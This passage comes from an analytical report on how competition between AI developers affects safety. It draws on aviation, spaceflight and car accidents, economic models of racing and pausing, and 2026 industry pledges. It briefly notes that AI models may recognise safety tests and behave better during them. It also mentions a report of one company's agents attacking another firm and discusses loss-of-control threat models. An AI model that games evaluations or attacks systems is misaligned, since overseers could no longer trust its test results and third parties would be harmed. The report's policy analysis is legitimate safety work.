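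Competition raised pass rates for cars from 2000 or earlier but had almost no effect on newer ones, because a small change in the test made cheating harder. A mechanic could hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also reset several indicators that became ready again only after the car had been driven. Older cars could pass with two indicators not ready, while newer ones could have only one. If AI safety tests were as hard to fake as the one for newer cars, competition might weaken them less, though nobody has shown that such tests are possible for deception or loss of control.

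### When competition improves the work

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, studied security flaws that several software companies had in common. Companies fixed a flaw faster when more of their direct competitors shared it. They also did so when companies in other markets shared it, so fear of losing customers can't be the only reason. Once one company publishes a fix, attackers may learn of the flaw, and every other company that has it must hurry. The study measures how quickly companies fixed flaws, not how many they shipped, so a company could release software too early and still do well on this measure.

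Evidence from a wider range of companies also favours competition. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that engaged in misconduct later did worse in the market, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. These are mostly correlations, and they concern harms that companies can count and outsiders can often discover.

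The studies disagree less than they seem to, because the people who could see poor work were in different positions:

| Work | Who can see that it is poor | Who is harmed | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Other scientists, from public scores | Scientists who use or redo the work | Lower quality |
| Emissions tests | The driver, who wants the car to pass | People who breathe the polluted air | More lenient tests |
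| Security fixes | Customers, once the flaw is known | The same customers | Faster fixes |

Competition is most likely to make a product safer when customers can see a fault, are harmed by it and can buy from someone else. Emissions testing meets only some of these conditions, because drivers can tell when a test is lenient but benefit from it. In the protein studies, the reward for being first led researchers to hurry even though other scientists could see the quality scores.

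Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms need not encourage misconduct, for example if firms respond to newcomers by specialising or if choosing to cheat provokes an emotional response.

### Which studies resemble each catastrophe pathway

Accidents that customers often see, such as an AI agent deleting files, resemble the software flaws, so competition probably makes them rarer or shorter-lived. The studies don't show whether this also holds for an accident that happens once in a million uses, because none of them measured harms that rare.

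Misuse of AI most resembles emissions testing, because an attacker wants a model that refuses nothing and the harm falls on people who have no say in which model the attacker uses. Few customers are attackers, but filters also block legitimate work by biologists and security staff, so a developer could gain ordinary customers by loosening them. In emissions testing, new garages responded most strongly to competition. Similarly, some AI developers trying to catch up have published models with weak safeguards, though a lack of money could also explain this.

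Loss of control more closely resembles the protein races. Managers decide how long to investigate a warning sign while a rival may be about to move ahead, and customers know too little to punish a short investigation. Coming second may also hurt an AI developer far more than it hurts a scientist, who loses about a fifth of the citations. If so, the studies of biologists could understate the pressure on developers. But a developer's managers could be among the victims if they lost control of a model, whereas biologists risk little by publishing a flawed structure.

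The same reasoning gives little insight into wars between states over AI, because all of these studies involved individuals or organisations competing for money, customers or credit, not governments that feared an attack.

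## Accidents under competition in aviation, spaceflight and cars

Aircraft makers, space agencies and car companies have raced one another for decades, and official investigators have studied their worst failures far more closely than anyone has studied an AI developer. Almost any accident has a rival somewhere in the background, so the presence of one proves little. Four questions help to separate accidents that competition caused from those that merely happened during a competition:

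1. Was a rival close?
2. Do documents show that people gave up safety to save time?
3. Did that decision cause the failure?
4. Would an organisation without rivals have done the same?

Nobody can rerun history to answer the last question, so the best evidence is what an organisation planned before its rival acted, or what similar organisations did when they had no rival.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor misreported the angle at which the plane met the air. In response, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

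Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising up to 15 percent greater fuel efficiency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes Boeing's response. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 and that the right answer was probably a new small plane towards the end of the decade. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than ten years, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing was selling a 737 with new engines. One analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

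The new engines were larger and the 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up. This made the plane more likely to pitch up in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS to counter that.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more planes, so the clause could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million.

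Boeing's records show how these aims affected safety decisions. In 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing to save money. In 2013 managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it might have required simulator training. That June, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing delivered the plane with that vulnerability.

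The most serious record is of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the airlines or its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about the result.

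Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to track the schedule, but most of the decisions on record gave up safety to save money rather than time. Competition can weaken safety through pressure on price as well as on speed.

Indonesia's investigators linked the 737 MAX's design to the Lion Air crash, concluding that Boeing and the FAA "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control" (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). They also blamed others. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) lists nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst. A Florida repair firm had miscalibrated the sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

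A different crew had survived the same fault on the same plane a day earlier. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, told them which switches would cut the power to the system. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the manual with the FAA's permission. The effort to avoid simulator training was therefore probably part of the cause, since training on this failure could have taught every crew to use those switches.

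The events of 2011 are good evidence that Boeing would have acted differently without rivals. It could have kept selling the existing 737 while it designed a new plane, and Southwest would have had less power to demand a discount. But the House committee also heard from employees who blamed a change of culture after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, when financial goals began to outweigh engineering. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, about six times what it saved by not designing a new plane. A company with those priorities might have relied on a single sensor even without competition from Airbus.

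Airbus also put new engines on its A320 under the same rivalry, without a comparable disaster. But Airbus had moved first, and the A320 sits higher off the ground, so its engineers had an easier task. Competition best explains why Boeing built the MAX so quickly from an old design, but Boeing's culture and weak oversight better explain why the flaw was still there when the plane began carrying passengers.

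### Apollo 1, Soyuz 1 and Challenger

In January 1967 three American astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo capsule during a launch-pad rehearsal. The cabin contained pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely, and the crew couldn't open the hatch in time. Investigators thought "some minor malfunction" had most probably started the fire, according to NASA's *Moonport*. *Apollo Disaster*, a newspaper report on Papers Past, says their best guess was a short circuit in damaged wiring and quotes their finding that "adequate safety precautions were neither established nor observed".

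The United States was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon, and President Kennedy had promised a landing before 1970. In a book, Eric Bergaust accused NASA of putting speed above safety while denying that it was in a race. *Chariots for Apollo*, an official NASA history, replies that schedules were only part of the explanation, and quotes Gus Grissom, who died in the Apollo 1 fire, calling spaceflight "a risky business". This reply is weak because Grissom's acceptance of risk doesn't show that the schedule was harmless.

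There is better evidence that NASA failed to see the danger. It had used pure oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules without a fatal fire. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said "we overlooked the possibility of a spacecraft fire", according to Time's *Blind Spot*. Six of the eight board members worked for NASA, which could have made them lenient, but they harshly criticised the whole programme.

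The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* starts from the principle that both safety and mission success require a reliable spacecraft. The board also warned that it had searched for error and had not tried to give a complete picture of the programme. The same caution applies to every accident inquiry, because investigators who look for haste in a failed project will usually find some, but they seldom check how much there was in projects that succeeded.

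Three months after the Apollo fire, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. The Soviet Union had flown no cosmonauts for two years, while the United States had completed ten crewed Gemini flights. Soviet officials put Komarov on the next Soyuz after all three uncrewed ones had gone badly wrong. One destroyed itself after going off course, one caught fire on the launch pad, and one landed with a hole burned in its heat shield.

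Soviet inquiry papers stayed secret for decades, so much of what we know about the political pressure comes from the memoirs and diaries of people involved. This is weaker evidence than Boeing's emails, but the decision to skip another uncrewed test flight is not in doubt. That flight might have revealed the parachute fault, though the parachute could also have worked by chance. Without a rival, the programme would have had much less reason to hurry.

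Both countries then stopped flying crews, the Americans for about 20 months and the Soviets for about 18. They lost far more time than their haste could have saved. Both paused during a close race, but only after people had died.

Schedule pressure was better documented in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven people in January 1986. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through a joint. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that NASA's plan to reach 24 flights a year had strained the whole programme.

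In this case people clearly traded safety for time, and the trade caused the failure. The rivalry was weaker, though. Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle for satellite launches, but NASA was mainly trying to keep promises it had made to its own government. When the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA no longer had a comparable rival, yet investigators again found schedule pressure, this time to finish part of the International Space Station by February 2004. NASA had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date, much like Boeing's clock.

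### The Pinto, Uber and Cruise

In the familiar version of the Ford Pinto story, Ford rushed out a small car in 1970 to compete with Volkswagen and Japanese companies, knew that its fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions, and calculated that paying for the deaths was cheaper than fixing the car. In 1980, the law professor Epstein recorded the accusation that Ford had acted with "undue haste" to sell a car weighing less than 2,000 pounds and costing less than $2,000. A year later, a California appeal court agreed that the Pinto had been a "rush project" in which styling came before engineering.

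In the memo, Ford did weigh the cost of adding an $11 part to 12.5 million vehicles, about $137 million, against a benefit of about $49.5 million. The benefit came from avoiding 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700. But in 1991 the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed that the memo concerned fires after rollovers in American cars generally, not the Pinto's rear-end fires. Ford had written it for regulators, as WardsAuto explains, and the value of a life came from the government.

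Schwartz also found that far fewer people died in rear-end Pinto fires than the thousands some had claimed. Federal investigators had counted 27. Other small American cars of the time also had the fuel tank behind the rear axle. Schwartz still thought it plausible that Ford had rejected improvements because of their cost, knowing that more people might die. The case is weaker evidence about racing than its fame suggests, because the competitive pressure on Ford was mostly on price and the usual design of the period explains much of the danger.

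The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of Uber's fatal test crash in 2018 was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its drivers. The company had cut the staff in each test car from two to one the previous autumn.

Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't prepared it for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second to brake because Uber had added a delay to avoid false alarms. Braking hard at once could have cut the car's speed from about 40 miles per hour to perhaps 10 or 15.

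Engineers had switched off Volvo's own emergency brake because, according to the NTSB, Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo's system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations. Uber was behind Waymo, Google's sister company, in developing self-driving cars. A wish to impress rivals or managers may have been a motive, but the NTSB did not establish this or list it among the causes.

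In October 2023, Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was competing with Waymo in San Francisco when a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Official findings focused on what Cruise told the authorities. California suspended its driverless permits 22 days after the crash and accused it of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. No official inquiry found that it had skipped a test to catch up with Waymo. Having a close rival may have made a suspension more damaging and honesty less attractive, but a company without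 rivals would also have wanted to protect its permit.

| Case | Was a rival close? | Safety given up for time? | Did this cause the failure? | Likely without a rival? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Yes, though more often for money | In part | Probably not | Competition was a major cause |
| Apollo 1 | Yes | Alleged, with little proof | Unclear | Quite possibly | Competition may have contributed |
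| Soyuz 1 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably not so soon | Probably a major cause, from weaker records |
| Challenger | Not very | Yes | Yes | Probably | Deadlines mattered more than rivals |
| Ford Pinto | Yes | Some haste, but mainly for money | In part | Quite possibly | A modest effect, through price |
| Uber | Yes | Staff cuts and delayed braking, for unclear reasons | In part | Unclear | Possible but unproven |
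| Cruise | Yes | Not in official findings | No evidence | Probably | Little evidence |

Boeing, the Soviet Union in 1967, Uber and Cruise were all trying to catch up. This fits the models in which a competitor slightly behind takes more risks than the leader, though seven famous failures are too small and selective a sample to confirm this pattern.

### Competition under a strict regulator

Airline deregulation is a better test because it covers ordinary years as well as disasters. In 1978 Congress let American airlines choose their own routes and fares. Competition increased sharply, but the FAA's safety rules stayed in force. If competition alone made airlines dangerous, accidents should have risen.

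Accident rates did not rise after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. *Airline Safety Debate*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, describes a study of major airlines from 1964 to 1986 that found no harm to safety. The economist Nancy Rose extended the accident trend from 1955 to 1977 and found that rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to that line or slightly below it.

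This evidence can't rule out a moderate effect. If the old trend predicted four fatal accidents a year, the expected total over nine years would be 36, and chance alone could easily produce up to 47. A real increase of almost a third could therefore be mistaken for chance. But the evidence does count against the idea that fierce competition overwhelms a working safety regulator.

Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality*, however, found that among 35 large airlines between 1957 and 1986, the less profitable ones had more accidents, especially the smaller ones. In her later review of the research, Rose treats whether safety fell after deregulation as a separate question from why some airlines are safer than others. Competition may push a few weak airlines to cut corners even while the industry as a whole becomes safer.

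However, a later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its own target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which results differed from the target, in either direction. A small saving matters most to managers who are about to narrowly hit or miss a goal. Two AI developers that are almost level may also be tempted to save on safety before a release.

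Airlines also share safety information that competitors would normally keep to themselves. In December 1974 a TWA plane hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and almost made the same mistake, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system, run by NASA instead of the FAA, where pilots from any airline can report errors. The FAA generally doesn't punish unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly. Staff remove names and share the lessons with the whole industry.

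Crash-test ratings have also led car companies to compete on safety. The US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979, and a European programme followed in 1997. One of the first cars it tested, the Rover 100, received one star out of four. Sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making the car within about a year. The ratings let buyers compare cars on crash safety, which they cared about but couldn't judge in a showroom.

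Companies also design their products to pass specific tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that side. When the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings in 2016, only one did equally well. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. AI models that recognise safety tests may also behave better during them, even without instruction from their developers.

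### What carries over to AI

The strongest similarity to AI is that serious defects can stay hidden. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash, although Boeing had a warning from 2012 in its files. Good early results from an AI model, like those 17 months without a crash, are weak evidence that it has no rare and serious flaw. The pace of releases makes this worse, since at the recent rate about ten new leading AI models would appear in 17 months.

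Launching a model the day before a rival's event, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, puts testers under the same kind of pressure that Boeing faced when an airline was about to sign with Airbus. The Challenger and Columbia cases suggest that easing competition would not remove this pressure, because organisations also set deadlines for themselves.

AI differs from aviation most in regulation. Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before a new model can carry passengers, but no American regulator has to give similar approval to a new AI model. The MAX shows that approval alone isn't enough. Boeing employees did some of the FAA's checks, and at least four of them knew about the 10-second test and didn't report it. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry. People who check an AI developer from the inside would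 need to answer to someone other than the developer.

Accidents in these industries are also limited in scale. A plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, so regulators can learn from one and prevent the next, though they sometimes fail to. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the Boeing 737 MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but let it keep flying. Three months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, and the FAA grounded the plane within three days. If an AI developer lost control of a very capable model, there might be no second chance, and nobody could withdraw a model whose weights were already public.

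Fear of consequences may not be enough to prevent accidents either. By early 2020 Boeing estimated that the crashes would cost it nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest under the simulator clause. Had Boeing expected that cost, it would have paid for the training. Its managers seem to have underestimated the danger, and an AI developer's managers could also underestimate the danger of a failure that has never happened before.

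AI testers can run a model through millions of simulated situations without risking a life, whereas a test pilot can fly only a limited number of hours. This advantage is much smaller if the model distinguishes the simulations from real use.

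## Whether competing developers can slow down

A developer can slow down alone for some weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026 and stayed among the leaders, so the strong form of the race argument, that no developer can slow down unless its rivals do, is too strong. But a delay long enough for safety research to catch up would probably need rivals to wait too, and they may have no reason to.

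Economists published two models of this problem in the autumn of 2026. Their conclusions differ, mainly because only one model accounts for how companies react to each other.

### Holding back out of self-interest

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can move at any speed from zero to a maximum, and change speed at any moment. A "safety threshold", which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms face the same hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms that race go at full speed, and firms that pace advance with the threshold.

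In an invented example, racing adds 20 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth, and a rival's racing subtracts 10. The threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm advances, and the hazard above it is constant. Profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace. Pacing together lowers each firm's growth by 5 points, which is worthwhile if the hazard is above 5 percent a year. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up 10 points of growth, half of what racing would add.

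These two costs produce the model's three outcomes. When the hazard is below 5 percent a year, firms can't keep up a joint slowdown, because either would gain by racing. Between 5 and 10 percent, a joint slowdown and universal racing are both stable, because each firm will do what it expects its rival to do. Above 10 percent, a joint slowdown is stable and universal racing isn't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

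The strong form of the race argument fails in the third case, and in the second it holds only if the firms believe it. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms that keep to the threshold give up less speed. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of the firms' maximum speed, the limits would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent.

Firms can also wait too long to slow down. Suppose the hazard is 8 percent a year and firms discount future profits by 15 percent a year. Two evenly matched firms that had passed the threshold would pause for up to about 2.3 years while safety caught up. If catching up would take longer, they would keep racing, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth while their existing models remained dangerous. If Lifland is right that making superintelligence safe would take many years, voluntary pacing is less likely to work.

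Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. In the example, firms can sustain pacing with a delay in seeing each other's progress of up to about eight years if the hazard is 8 percent, but only two years if it is 6 percent and five months if it is 5.2 percent. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when firms only just find pacing worthwhile. Evaluators who work inside companies could help by reporting internal progress before release.

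The model has only two firms, which agree on how large the hazard is and lose nothing in a disaster except profits. A firm that cared about the damage to everyone else would be more willing to slow down. But real developers disagree about the danger, and in the example a firm that estimated the hazard at 3 percent would not slow down to match one that estimated it at 8 percent.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

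*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models three companies that each choose a share of their computing power for capability research and cannot change it later in response to the others. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The companies hurry for two reasons. First, a company that arrives a year before a rival multiplies its odds of winning the market against that rival by 2.5. Second, although a catastrophe caused by any company destroys them all, each company takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

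Gan measures these forces by how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. Under a rule shared by all three companies, the threshold is 0.25 percent, the monthly cost of waiting for money. It rises to 0.75 percent if each company counts only a third of the danger, and to 8.3 percent if they also compete for the prize.

| Situation | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
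|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule pace, the others adjust | About 20 for the others | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Companies race for the prize but count all the danger they add | About 37 | 33% |
| Companies share the danger but speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 | 5.8% |

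Making the prize independent of speed removes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the unlimited common rule. If companies already counted all the danger they add, the same change would remove only 27 points. The link between speed and the prize does more harm when companies ignore some of that danger, and ignoring it does more harm when the link is in place. The share of the gap due to each therefore depends on which is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, the link accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

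The last row describes something close to a halt, in which companies would put 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, compared with 50 percent when racing. The rule that allows a delay of up to 12 months is closer to what politicians might accept, and it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

Every situation in the table also assumes that companies spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety. If all of them had to spend 25 percent, the risk under the unlimited common rule would fall to 4.1 percent. In a race it would fall only to 53.6 percent, partly because the companies would respond to the extra safety by speeding up.

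One company's restraint achieves about 27 percent of what the common rule does at the same pace, but it still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. The rivals also slow down, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. In the model, however, rivals can respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up when the prize is small compared with the value of surviving.

Most surprisingly, all companies in the model would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each company's research would advance a frontier they all shared, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. The model also considers only the danger from misalignment, so it leaves out attackers who could use the published findings.

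These results depend heavily on the inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the prize so that companies choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The finding that the prize matters a great deal therefore follows partly from the assumption that companies race hard. If the danger at full speed is 25 percent, the prize's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the danger is below about 12 percent, no prize is strong enough to make the companies race as hard as the model assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though those surveys didn't cover a period of such fast progress.

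The two models differ most on whether a pledge to slow down can hold. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge collapses because each company gains by breaking it and nobody can retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the threat that a rival will start racing can be enough to make companies keep a pledge, if the rival would notice a breach.

### A letter, an essay and an accord

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Asking for the means to slow down is easier than promising to slow down, but the signatures show that many employees of the competing companies did not want to go as fast as possible.

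Amodei took up the phrase in September and gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He said pacing meant taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm that companies had done so, and did not mean halting training. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

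Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. If rivals prefer to slow down together, as in the middle case of their model, such statements could help each company expect the others to slow down. But the statements are easy to make, and a company that planned to keep racing would also gain if its rivals believed it was slowing down.

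On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

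The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies may go. Even if the government later turned the four layers into law, as the accord allows, each company would still choose its own speed. Gan therefore predicts that the accord will not slow the race. It could still make the race safer. If audits made safety research more productive, companies in the model would speed up, but this would offset only 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

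The accord also doesn't require companies to publish audit results. This matters for Fudenberg and Koh's argument because an auditor who sees a company's internal models helps sustain pacing only if rivals learn what the auditor saw.

Developers kept releasing new models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is scathing about Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google didn't break any promise, since the accord doesn't limit speed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

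Release dates are a poor measure of restraint, because companies do much of the work on a model months before release. The dates on which companies start training new models and begin using them for their own research would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely learn those dates.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. This bears more directly on the speed of development than a release date does. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage from Amodei's essay. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

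Even so, the delay is small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, since almost nine such delays would add up to only one year. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which could slow it more than the delay does.

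Anthropic's second measure is a 14-day wait before a new model helps with research on its successors, with an exemption for safety work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei regards the rule as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would slow development only a little now, and would slow it most if AI development began to accelerate out of control. If a company takes 180 days to build each new model, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8 percent. If AI shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would double it, and a 60-day wait would make it more than five times as long. The wait would slow a company less if the previous model were almost as good at research, since staff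 could keep using it in the meantime.

### Whether anyone can check

The objection that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay also applies to the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume training, and which projects count as safety work and so are exempt from the waiting period.

The blog partly answers the objection by noting that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement can bring legal penalties. Its author therefore believes that the company did delay something. The prospectus is reasonable evidence of a delay but weaker evidence of its length, and it doesn't show whether a chip shortage or some other problem would have caused part of the delay anyway.

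Anthropic's embedded evaluators could partly verify the delay if they had seen the original schedule and were free to publish what they knew. The delay's direct benefit depends less on verification, because better-protected weights are harder to steal whether or not anyone believes the company. But verification matters a great deal for getting other companies to follow, because a rival that can't tell whether the pause is real has little reason to pause too.

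OpenAI complained of the same problem that day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

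OpenAI suggests tracking progress mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each agreed level. OpenAI promised to publish its own perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive. Publishing such figures could let rivals see one another's progress earlier, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend. But in some of the earlier race models, developers who know more about their rivals take greater risks.

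Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity, the proposal's measure, is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

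### When rivals agree to slow down

A company can delay its own model without asking anyone, but agreeing with competitors to slow down is legally riskier. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on prices or to limit output. Courts judge many other agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, a test known as the rule of reason. A court could see a joint slowdown as a safety standard or as an agreement to withhold better products from customers. This legal uncertainty is why Amodei wants government support for some kinds of coordination.

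Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to the development of standards. That leaves room for companies to agree on how to test a model, but whether they could agree on when to train one is less clear. A law firm that Gan cites says even the accord's regular meetings may raise competition concerns, although the accord doesn't limit the speed of development.

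Gan's model gives some support for treating a common rule on research differently from a price agreement, but it contains no prices and can't show that customers would be better off. Under the rule, companies would move computing power from research to serving customers, who would get more use of existing models and wait longer for better ones.

Legislation would avoid much of the difficulty, since companies that obey the same law don't have to agree with one another. The two November proposals differ on this point. According to Diario TI, OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role, while Amodei wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, with the power to block their training or deployment. OpenAI's plan therefore faces the legal doubt more directly. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says Amodei's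 plan has a different weakness because it depends on a regulator whose officials may themselves misuse the power to stop a company.

Companies would still be tempted to cheat if a law or an agreement required them to wait. If every company waited 90 days, their relative positions would stay the same, so one that secretly waited only 30 would gain two months on all the others. That is longer than the median lead at the frontier, which lasts about seven weeks.

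### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, so two 90-day waits could use up a 6-month lead. The loss would be smaller if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, because they would have less to copy.

In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*) gave the same deadline for the next exchange.

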